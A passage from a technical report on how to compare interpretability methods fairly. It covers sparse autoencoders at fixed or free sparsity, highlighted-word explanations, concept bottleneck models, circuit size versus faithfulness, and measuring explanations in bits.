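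The reply holds only if the extra latents don't hide a difference between the dictionaries. Suppose one dictionary reproduces a simple token with one latent and another needs 20. At $k = 32$, both have almost no error on that token, so the comparison doesn't show the first dictionary's advantage. Repeating the comparison at several values of $k$, including very small ones, would reveal it.

### A swap test

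Researchers don't have to choose between the two kinds of comparison if they can measure features and allocation separately. The following swap test is this report's proposal, not an established procedure. It runs two dictionaries, one trained with TopK (A) and one with BatchTopK (B), each under two rules. The fixed rule keeps the 32 largest values on every token. The free rule keeps every value above a single threshold, set for each dictionary so that it also keeps an average of 32 per token on the test text. The errors below are invented.

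| Dictionary | Fixed rule | Free rule | Gain from free rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trained with TopK) | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| B (trained with BatchTopK) | 0.204 | 0.170 | 0.034 |
| Gain from B over A | −0.004 | 0.020 | |

A standard comparison would report only that the error falls from 0.200 to 0.170, a gain of 0.030. To split this gain, average the effect of changing the rule over both dictionaries, and the effect of changing the dictionary over both rules:

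$$\text{allocation} = \tfrac12\big[(A_{\text{fixed}} - A_{\text{free}}) + (B_{\text{fixed}} - B_{\text{free}})\big]$$

$$\text{features} = \tfrac12\big[(A_{\text{fixed}} - B_{\text{fixed}}) + (A_{\text{free}} - B_{\text{free}})\big]$$

The two parts always add up to the total. In the example, allocation accounts for 0.022 and features for 0.008.

In the example, B is slightly worse than A under the fixed rule and clearly better under the free one. B's directions may still be no worse than A's, because a dictionary trained under one rule can perform worse under the other, just as a TopK SAE does at the wrong $k$. The formulas split the effect of this mismatch evenly between allocation and features, so researchers should report all four errors alongside the split. They could also reduce the mismatch by freezing the directions and briefly retraining each encoder under the new rule.

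Gao and colleagues ran roughly half of this test. They replaced TopK with a single threshold in trained SAEs, so the number of active latents varied between tokens. For SAEs trained with TopK, the two rules gave the same error at the same average number of active latents when that average was below the training $k$. Above it, the threshold gave a higher error. For SAEs trained with Multi-TopK, the two rules gave almost the same error at every average.

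In those dictionaries, free division alone gained almost nothing. This suggests that much of BatchTopK's advantage over TopK comes from what an SAE learns when it trains under free division. The evidence is indirect because Gao and colleagues didn't test a dictionary trained that way. They also scaled all activations to the same length, so the threshold couldn't favour a token just for having a longer activation.

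### Fixed lengths for highlighted words

Researchers who study highlighted words have long compared methods at fixed lengths. Many methods give every word an importance score, and someone has to decide how many of the top words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions in ERASER. One is to mark the same number of words in every text of a dataset, equal to the average number that human annotators marked. The other is to try five lengths, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and average the results:

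$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{b=0}^{|B|}\big[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_b)\big]$$

$m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x \setminus r_b$ is the text without the words in bin $b$, and $|B|$ is 5. If deleting the five sets lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, the sum is 0.90 and the score is 0.90/6, or 0.15. The sixth term, with nothing deleted, is zero. Each bin covers the same share of every text, so longer texts again get more words.

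Every scoring method gets the same number of words in each bin, so differences in the score come from which words each method ranks highest. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME (which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered texts), 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random words. DeYoung and colleagues also tested models that choose their own words, without holding them to a common length. A model that could select any words predicted better than one restricted to whole sentences, and DeYoung and colleagues suspect that the amount of text each could select may explain the difference.

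Equal length doesn't guarantee a single ranking. On the same reviews, attention scored better than gradients on sufficiency, which compares the prediction from the marked words alone with the original. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is also problematic because, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out, a text reduced to its marked words may look unlike anything the model saw in training. Equal lengths don't remove this problem, which may well be worst in the smallest bins.

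Chrysostomou and Aletras let the explanation's length vary up to a fixed limit. For each text, their method deletes the top word, then the top two, and so on, and measures how much the model's output changes each time. It then keeps the length that changed the output most. With a limit of 20 per cent, the average length was 16 per cent on short sentiment texts and news articles and 15 per cent on reading comprehension. With a limit of 10 per cent on medical abstracts, it was 7 per cent.

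They also choose the scoring method for each text in the same way, both alone and together with the length. Their four combinations have the same layout as the swap test, with the choice of words in place of the dictionary. The table gives normalised comprehensiveness for individually selected words. Higher is better, so the last two columns apply the swap-test formulas to the published scores with the signs reversed.

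| Texts | Both fixed | Length chosen | Scoring chosen | Both chosen | Due to length | Due to scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.55 | −0.020 | 0.030 |
| News | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.39 | −0.015 | 0.125 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.035 | 0.165 |

On all four datasets, choosing the scoring method contributed more than choosing the length. Flexible-length explanations were shorter on average, which put them at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. On the other hand, the method picks whatever changes the output most when deleted, which is close to the definition of comprehensiveness, so part of any improvement is built in. Choosing the length lowered sufficiency, a more independent check, on all four datasets, for instance from 0.68 to 0.61 on sentiment,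 as one would expect from shorter explanations.

Some explanations have a fixed length for practical reasons. When a US lender refuses credit, it must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that names the $k$ factors that contributed most to the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. This is equivalent to choosing the $k$ factors with the highest mean contribution. The mean is a sensible criterion only when the length is fixed, because a comparison across lengths would always favour a single reason. If the contributions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the highest mean is 0.9 with one reason and 0.7 with two.

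With a fixed length, an applicant refused for one overwhelming reason still receives several, just as the start marker receives 32 latents. An applicant with more than $k$ principal reasons doesn't receive them all, although the official interpretation of the rules forbids leaving any out.

Length is harder to hold equal when explanations are free text. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), templates that list important words average 10 words, while templates that combine words and sentences average about 46. A difference in usefulness between the two could come from the format or from the extra text.

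### Counting concepts in image classifiers

Concept bottleneck models raise the same question for images. Such a model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "yellow head" or "pointed beak", then calculates the class as a weighted sum of these scores. The concepts with non-zero weights explain the decision. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, propose comparing these models at an equal number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

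$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

$C$ is the number of classes, $K$ the number of concepts, and $W_{ij}$ the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$.

Their main reason for limiting size is that a model with enough concepts can be accurate even if the concepts mean nothing. Suppose the underlying network describes each image with $d$ numbers, and each "concept" is a random mixture of them. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of $K$ such concepts can approximate any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the original numbers, with an expected squared error of at most

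$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{K}{d}\Big)\|w\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on how much the numbers vary. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at $K = d$. With 512 numbers, 512 random concepts lose nothing. High accuracy then says little about whether the concepts are meaningful, a problem known as information leakage.

To reach a given NEC, Srivastava and colleagues gradually weaken a penalty on the weights until the number of non-zero weights is close to the target, then remove the smallest weights to match it exactly. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average over 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, random concepts scored 67.6 per cent at an NEC of 5, compared with 84.1 for an earlier method, LF-CBM, and 88.6 for their own VLG-CBM. On CUB, which has 200 bird species, and with a network already trained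 on birds, random concepts scored 68.9 per cent, well above LF-CBM's 53.5 and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.8. Leakage was therefore still possible with five concepts per class.

As with TopK, a model should be judged at the size it was trained for. If a model is trained with many concepts and users are shown only the top five, its prediction can depend on concepts they don't see. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by removing all but the five largest weights for each class. The prediction changed for 49 per cent of images with LF-CBM and for 81 and 98 per cent with two other methods that had no limit on NEC, but for only 0.12 per cent with VLG-CBM, which was trained at an NEC of 5.

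Matching methods on NEC equalises only the average number of weights per class. All images of a class share the same set of weights, but some classes can have more weights than others. At an NEC of 5, most classes in VLG-CBM had about five and a few had more. Later papers don't always match even the average exactly. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compares methods at an average NEC near 30, but the actual values range from about 27 to 33. With one of the paper's two networks, its model used 5 per cent more concepts than LF-CBM and scored 66.3 per cent on ImageNet, against LF-CBM's 66.0. The extra concepts could account for a margin that small.

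De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that NEC limits the model's whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total. That may be too few if one class covers very different images, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, even though any single image needs only a handful.

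Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), is the smallest number of concepts that together supply 95 per cent of the total contribution for a given image and class. A concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two supply 90 per cent and the first three 96, so the count is 3. De Santis and colleagues then average the counts over images and classes, so again some images can have long explanations and others short ones.

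At an average NCC of 5, their own model, which takes its concepts from an SAE, reached 73.7 per cent accuracy on CUB, compared with 76.7 per cent for the original network. They left the original VLG-CBM out of this comparison because of leakage. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of only 1.5. Its training data marked each concept only in images of the class that concept belonged to, so learning to detect a concept was almost the same as learning to detect the class. When they marked concepts in all images instead, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts.

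## Holding faithfulness equal and comparing circuit size

Researchers can also fix how well an explanation must fit and compare how large it has to be. The claim that Gated SAEs need half as many active latents for comparable fidelity is one such comparison. This approach makes most sense when an explanation has to fit well enough to serve a particular purpose. A circuit that reproduces 40 per cent of a behaviour leaves most of it unexplained, however few edges it has, so someone checking whether a model relies on an applicant's name would rather read a larger circuit that reproduces 90 per cent.

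Faithfulness suits this approach because it has a natural full mark of 1, at which the circuit matches the whole model.

### Finding a circuit of a given size

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Nobody can test every subset of them, so researchers score the edges and build circuits from the top of the ranking. The most direct score comes from overwriting one edge with its value from the contrasting input and measuring how far the model's preference for the right answer moves. This is activation patching, and it takes a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once:

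$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v m$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ on the original input, $z_u^*$ is its output on the contrasting input, and $\nabla_v m$ is the rate at which the preference $m$ changes with the input to node $v$. If the output were a single number that went from 2 to 5, and the rate were −0.4, the estimated effect would be −1.2. The rate may change between the two inputs, so a variant called EAP-IG averages it over several steps, and Mueller and colleagues use five.

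Researchers average each edge's score over many prompts, keep the $k$ edges with the largest averages, replace the values of all the others with those from the contrasting input, and measure faithfulness. Repeating this for several values of $k$ gives a curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

The ranking is imperfect because it scores each edge separately, while the test overwrites thousands of edges at once. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, exact activation patching did far worse than the estimates on one model, even though it should give the best scores. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the result. The size at which a method reaches a given level of faithfulness is therefore only an upper limit on the size needed. A better search might find a smaller circuit in the same model.

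### A target or an area

One way to compare two curves is to choose a target $\tau$ and find the smallest circuit that reaches it:

$$k^*(\tau) = \min\{k : f(C_k) \ge \tau\}$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with $k$ edges. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the target is generally at least 80 per cent. The result is easy to understand, but if the curves cross, the winner depends on the target.

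Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods without choosing a single circuit size. Their benchmark, MIB, therefore uses the whole curve. If $s$ is the fraction of the model's edges in the circuit, its two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_s)\,ds, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_s)|\,ds$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The scores differ in how they treat circuits that outperform the model. Some edges work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a faithfulness above 1, such as 1.3. At that circuit size, the extra 0.3 raises CPR but counts as error in CMD. CPR suits someone looking for the parts that help with a task, while CMD suits someone who wants to explain everything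 the model does, including its mistakes.

CPR and CMD can be measured on different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition built on MIB. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, one version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. A single set of circuits can't produce both numbers, because CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, here 0.85. The CPR circuits probably keep only edges that help, while the CMD circuits keep edges with large effects in either direction. Different methods also led on the two scores. A method that filters out edges whose effect changes sign between samples of the data did especially well on CMD, while an average of four scoring methods had the best CPR.

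MIB also needs a common unit, because some methods select edges and others select whole nodes or single neurons. It counts a node as all its outgoing edges and a neuron as a proportional share of them. If a node has 100 outgoing edges and a circuit includes a quarter of its neurons, the circuit's size grows by 25. Methods that select whole nodes score badly under this rule. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the better node-level method had a CMD of 0.27, compared with 0.03 for its edge-level counterpart. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the number of edges that each node adds. The unit assumes that edges make a circuit hard to understand. It overstates the size of node-level circuits for a reader who studies each attention head once and then follows its connections easily.

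### Where the area puts its weight

The integrals run over the fraction of edges, so circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of the model's edges take up half the range of integration, while circuits with less than 1 per cent take up a hundredth. Almost all the circuits that people could hope to read are in that hundredth, since even 1 per cent of GPT-2 Small is 325 edges.

MIB's calculation preserves these proportions. It measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent) and joins the points with straight lines. The sizes are closely spaced at the small end, but each result is weighted by the width of the interval around its size. The result at 50 per cent has a weight of 0.40, and the result at 100 per cent, where the circuit is the whole model, has 0.25. The results at the four smallest sizes have a combined weight of 0.014.

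Suppose one method reaches perfect faithfulness at 1 per cent of edges and has zero faithfulness at all smaller sizes. Its CMD is 0.0065. A second method that reaches perfect faithfulness at 0.1 per cent has a CMD of 0. The second method's circuits are a tenth of the size, but the scores differ by less than 0.01. Many of the best results in the benchmark lie between 0.00 and 0.04, so large differences in the size of a readable circuit can be hard to see in the table.

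Under this weighting, a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model still gets a CPR of 0.25, because the last straight line rises from 0 to 1. Its CMD is 0.75, which is consistent with the 0.68 to 0.75 that random circuits got in the benchmark. One node-level method got a CPR of 0.26 for Llama 3.1 on school science questions, about what it would get for recovering nothing.

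A logarithmic axis gives every doubling of circuit size the same width, so small circuits get more weight than they do on a linear axis. The table compares the two axes for GPT-2 Small, with the logarithmic axis starting at one edge.

| Share of the model's edges in the circuit | Share of the area, fraction axis | Share of the area, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 1% | 56% |
| 1–10% | 9% | 22% |
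| 10–50% | 40% | 15% |
| 50–100% | 50% | 7% |

The logarithmic axis is closer to what readers care about, but its weighting is also arbitrary. It gives the step from one edge to two as much weight as the step from 10,000 to 20,000, although a circuit with one or two edges rarely explains anything. If one method's curve is higher at every size, both axes rank the two methods in the same order, but if the curves cross, the ranking can depend on which axis is used.

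### Two models that change places

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares two models using a single circuit-finding method, and their curves cross. Both models start from the same copy of GPT-2 Small and train on the same billion tokens. One trains normally, while the other, the robust model, also trains against an attack that slightly shifts the numbers representing each token to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. Both still solve more than 99 per cent of Mary-and-John sentences, so a difference in circuit size can't be explained simply by one model losing the skill.

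By the measures used for SAEs, the robust model is simpler. Elimadi trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average L0 of 32 on both models, and the reconstruction error was 2.65 per cent lower for the robust one. At the names and the final word of the test sentences, 1,196 of the robust model's latents were active on at least some prompts, compared with 1,612 for the standard model. If simpler activations meant simpler circuits, the robust model should need fewer edges at every level of faithfulness. Elimadi tested this using EAP-IG on 200 prompts.

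| Faithfulness target | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needs half as many edges as the robust model at 70 per cent faithfulness. The two need the same number at 80 and 85 per cent, and the robust model needs an eighth as many as the standard model at 95 per cent. Elimadi considers anything below 85 per cent too unfaithful to count as a circuit and draws conclusions only from the last three rows.

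The area under the curve favours the standard model, with 0.87 against 0.60. Elimadi calculates it on a logarithmic axis, where the maximum possible area is about 10.4, so these numbers are not on MIB's scale. They are low because very small circuits often did worse than no circuit. With four edges, faithfulness was about −1 for both models. All of the standard model's lead comes from circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges. On MIB's axis, the same published values favour the robust model, with areas of about 0.96 against 0.94. Which model does better therefore depends on the choice of target or axis.

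The sizes in the table are also imprecise, because Elimadi tested 16 sizes, most of them about twice the one before, and reports the first that reaches the target. A reported size of 1,000 means that the true size is above 512 and at most 1,000, so the two models' sizes, which tie at 85 per cent, could differ by almost a factor of two in either direction. At 90 per cent, the standard model's true size could be from about two to almost eight times the robust model's, and at 95 per cent from four to sixteen times. Small differences in faithfulness can also move a result to the next tested size. The standard model had a faithfulness of 0.89 with 2,000 edges and 0.90 with 4,000, so missing the 90 per cent target by one percentage point doubled its reported size.

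This comparison assumes that faithfulness rises with circuit size, which isn't always true. The robust model reached 0.97 with 2,000 edges, fell to 0.92 with 4,000 and rose to 0.98 with 8,000. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, suggest judging a circuit by the lowest faithfulness at its size or any larger size. Under this rule, the robust model needs 8,000 edges to reach 95 per cent and the standard model still needs 16,000, so the robust model's advantage falls from eightfold to twofold. The result at 90 per cent doesn't change.

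The robust models' advantage at high faithfulness is nevertheless fairly consistent. Elimadi trained six robust models with different attack settings, and four passed a check that their robustness was genuine. Those four needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90 per cent faithfulness and 2,000 to reach 95 per cent. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges at 90 per cent and 2,000 at 95 per cent, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The standard model's lead at 70 per cent is less reliable, since the robust model needed fewer edges there in the second pair. All the evidence comes from one small model and one task on which both versions were equally competent.

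### What replaces the rest of the model

Equal faithfulness means little unless researchers measure it in the same way. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the best-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. In the original test, which replaced the output of whole nodes with averages over other sentences, the circuit recovered a reported 87 per cent of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual edges instead, the scores were substantially higher, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they used values from a single other sentence instead of averages, and when they replaced nodes or edges at every token instead of only where the circuit didn't include them.

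The choice of what value replaces a removed edge's own can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One edge carries information the program needs about each token's position. Setting this edge to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. Replacing its value with the one from another input preserves the information, because the positions are the same in both inputs, so the circuit can omit the edge. A method tested with zeros would therefore need a larger circuit than one tested with values from another input, even if each found the correct circuit for its test.

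A test also favours methods that search for circuits using the same kind of replacement values as the test. MIB tests circuits with values from contrasting inputs. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it scored edges with contrasting inputs and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because scoring with contrasting inputs is closer to how MIB tests circuits.

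### Averaging faithfulness over prompts

Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect. The full model's effect on a prompt is the change in its preference when the original input replaces the contrasting one. The circuit's effect is that change measured when only the circuit can respond to the replacement. Researchers have to choose whether to average the effects across prompts before dividing, or to divide for each prompt and then average the ratios. This choice can change the result.

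| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The mean of the two ratios is 2.95, which suggests that the circuit is nothing like the model. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 9.5/10.1, or 0.94, which suggests a very good circuit. This ratio of sums is a mean of the same ratios weighted by the full model's effect on each prompt, so prompt A gets 99 per cent of the weight. At a faithfulness target of 85 per cent, a comparison would accept this circuit using the ratio of sums but find it far from the target using the mean of ratios.

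Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the Mary-and-John circuit. Its discoverers had averaged first and then divided. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts still spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit may match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts, and they urge researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

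Wu and colleagues think that extreme scores on single prompts are largely benign. They tested GPT-2 Small on choosing a singular or plural verb and searched for a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit more than one prompt. The scores still varied enormously. Unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1, was low for most prompts of one type but near 20 for one prompt. That prompt's unfaithfulness was 0.27 with only 31 edges and rose to about 80 at some larger sizes.

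The extreme scores are mostly due to the denominator, as they tended to occur on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, like prompt B. The plain gap between circuit and model tended instead to be larger on prompts with large effects. In the table, too, the gap is 0.4 on prompt B and 1.0 on prompt A.

The gap doesn't shrink in proportion to the effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling, in which the most important edges contribute much more when the model responds more strongly to a prompt, while the many minor ones contribute only a little more. Suppose the top edges contribute 9 and the minor ones 1 to a strong effect, while the top edges contribute 1.2 and the minor ones 0.8 to a weak effect. A circuit made of the top edges then misses 10 per cent of the strong effect and 40 per cent of the weak one. In two models and three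 tasks, Wu and colleagues found the correlations that this account predicts.

They therefore recommend the ratio of sums, which is less sensitive to prompts with weak effects. The usual way of finding circuits also adds up edge scores over prompts, so the ratio of sums matches the search's objective. However, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the full model's effect is 10 on two prompts and the circuit's is 5 on one and 15 on the other, the ratio of sums is a perfect 1. Adding up the absolute gaps and dividing by the total effect instead gives 10/20, an error of 50 per cent. For prompts A and B, the same calculation gives 1.4/10.1, or 14 per cent, so a weak effect doesn't distort this measure either.

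Whether it is benign for a circuit to respond more strongly than the full model also depends on what the explanation is for. A circuit that responds five times as strongly does a poor job of explaining why the model barely responded to a particular prompt. And if researchers require each prompt's circuit to meet the same faithfulness target, prompts with weak effects will tend to need larger circuits, because minor edges make up more of the total effect. A large circuit would then be as much a sign of a weak response as of a complicated computation.

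### One task, several circuits

Some of the variation between prompts is real. Wu and colleagues also compared the circuits for 1,000 verb-choice prompts built from different sentence templates, such as "The [nouns] from the [nouns]" or "The [noun] that the [nouns] [verb]". They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. In GPT-2 Small the prompts fell into two clear groups, and their circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. The circuits for one pair of prompts had 712 and 754 edges but shared only about 164. When Wu and colleagues tested one of these prompts with the other's circuit, the model went from preferring the right verb form by 0.12 to preferring the wrong one by 0.22.

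If a task has several circuits, the size of the circuit researchers find depends on how many sentence templates they include. Elimadi's prompts came in two name orders, and MIB fixes its own mix for each task. A wider mix could require more edges for the same faithfulness, even with the same model and method. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since there are unlimited ways to phrase it.

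A circuit can have high faithfulness even if it combines separate computations. Rai and colleagues combined two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box, and kept 5 per cent of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit for boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mix of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, higher than the box circuit. Of its edges, 28 per cent appeared in both specialised circuits, 15 per cent only in the one for addition, 55 per cent only in the one for boxes, and 2 per cent in neither. Judged by faithfulness and size, the mixed circuit looks like the best of the three.

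Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within tasks. They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first of several objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. These counts are for circuits with 5 per cent of the model's edges. Larger circuits would probably work on other variants more often, since the full model works on every variant by definition.

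To address this, they score the edges on each prompt and group prompts with similar scores before searching for one circuit per group. On a mix of two tasks in GPT-2 Small, this gave seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The method was less reliable at separating variants of the same task. It put the variants into different groups in all seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other variant, but the resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in only four. In pairs where at least one circuit had worked on the other variant, the groups were not consistently better separated than random ones.

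Sorting prompts makes size harder to define. If seven circuits each keep 5 per cent of the edges, the explanation of any one prompt contains 5 per cent, but the whole set can contain up to 35 per cent. The explanation also needs a rule for assigning a new prompt to a circuit, which Rai and colleagues leave for future work. Anyone comparing the set with a single circuit has to state which of these sizes they are using.

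Small circuits don't guarantee a single mechanism either. In 2025 OpenAI released transformers trained with most weights forced to zero, and found their circuits by removing parts while keeping the loss on a task at a target. The circuits were smaller than those in ordinary models. Wu and colleagues tested whether this was because the sparse models had merged the circuits for different templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a model with 3.7 million non-zero weights, out of 110 million, and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary model. On a second coding task it was 0.39 in both. Making the sparse models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may just have been reusing the same parts for different purposes.

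### When circuit size varies between prompts

A single circuit can vary in size from prompt to prompt if it specifies where in the text each edge acts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) argues that circuits should specify this. Ordinary methods add up an edge's scores over all tokens. An edge that helps at one token and hurts at another can therefore get a score near zero, and an edge with a small effect everywhere can outrank one with a large effect in a single place. Both errors make circuits larger than necessary, as does including an edge at every token when it is needed at only one.

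To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is "war", and in another prompt it is the two words "Black Plague". The method selects edges between spans, then converts them to edges between tokens. Assuming one token per word, an edge from the subject to a one-token span becomes one edge in the first prompt and two in the second, so the same circuit is larger on prompts with longer spans. Haklay and colleagues plot faithfulness against the average size over all prompts. When the task was to complete a year, as in the first prompt, circuits that distinguish token positions matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of that difference comes from how edges are counted, since an edge that applies at every token counts many times.

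Explanation size also varies when researchers set the same target for every prompt. Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025), which trace how a model arrives at its output on a single prompt, keep the parts that account for a chosen share of the influence on that output. This rule works like the number of contributing concepts (NCC) for image classifiers. A prompt with a few dominant parts gets a smaller graph than one with many equally influential parts.

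A comparison based on such graphs has to average their sizes, and the type of average can determine which method has the smaller circuits. Suppose one method needs 100 edges on one prompt and 10,000 on another, while a second method needs 800 and 8,000. The second method has the smaller ordinary mean (4,400 versus 5,050), but the first has the smaller geometric mean (1,000 versus about 2,530), which treats every doubling alike. As with latents, the ordinary mean is right if every part takes the same time to read. If long circuits take disproportionately more effort, even the ordinary mean understates the effort required by the method with the 10,000-edge circuit.

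## Counting bits instead of features

Average L0 doesn't account for how many latents the dictionary contains. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring explanations in bits instead. In its setup, a sender transmits a model's activations to a receiver within some tolerated error. With an SAE, the sender transmits only the active latents and their values. The receiver, who has a copy of the dictionary, adds up the directions to rebuild each activation. The number of bits sent is the explanation's description length. If two SAEs give the same error, the one with the shorter description length is the better explanation. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a version of Occam's razor.

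An earlier note in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggested defining features as whatever gives the simplest factorisation of the activations. A wider dictionary takes more bits to transmit but usually shortens the list of active latents, so the total number of bits might be lowest at an intermediate width.

### What one token costs

To transmit an active latent, the sender names it and gives its value. Naming one of $D$ latents takes $\log_2 D$ bits, for instance 10 bits for one of 1,024, because each bit halves the number of candidates. If each value takes $B$ bits, the message for one token has a length of at most about

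$$L_0 \times (B + \log_2 D)$$

Better codes can beat this bound, for example by giving common latents shorter names.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. Naming each active latent takes 14.6 bits and sending its value takes 7, so the message is 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, as they acknowledge, because its reconstruction explains only 93 per cent of the variance.

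Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary that works as a lookup table, with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent is ever active, so no dictionary can do better by L0. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one of the possible texts takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. They give the message length as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds the 7 bits for the value rather than multiplying by them, which gives 2,006. The SAE's message is still the shortest of the three, so their conclusion holds, but this correction makes the lookup table's message shorter than that of the dense activations rather than longer.

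The conclusion is less secure for a lookup table that holds only the activations in an actual dataset. With a billion tokens, naming an entry takes 30 bits and the whole message takes 37, far less than the SAE's 1,405. The SAE's message is shorter only if the dictionary is included. Each entry in the table takes another 5,376 bits and serves a single token, so the total is about 5,413 bits per token. The SAE's dictionary takes about 134 million bits at the same precision, but spread over a billion tokens this adds only 0.13 bits to each. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their formula because its size doesn't grow with the dataset, which is true of an ordinary SAE but not of this kind of table.

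### Where fewer latents take more bits

The formula changes how SAEs of different widths compare. At an average L0 of 32 and 7 bits per value, explanations take about 595 bits with 3,072 latents and 691 with 24,576. Comparing the two SAEs at equal L0 therefore allows the wider one 16 per cent more bits. To match the narrower one in bits, the wider one would need an average L0 of about 28.

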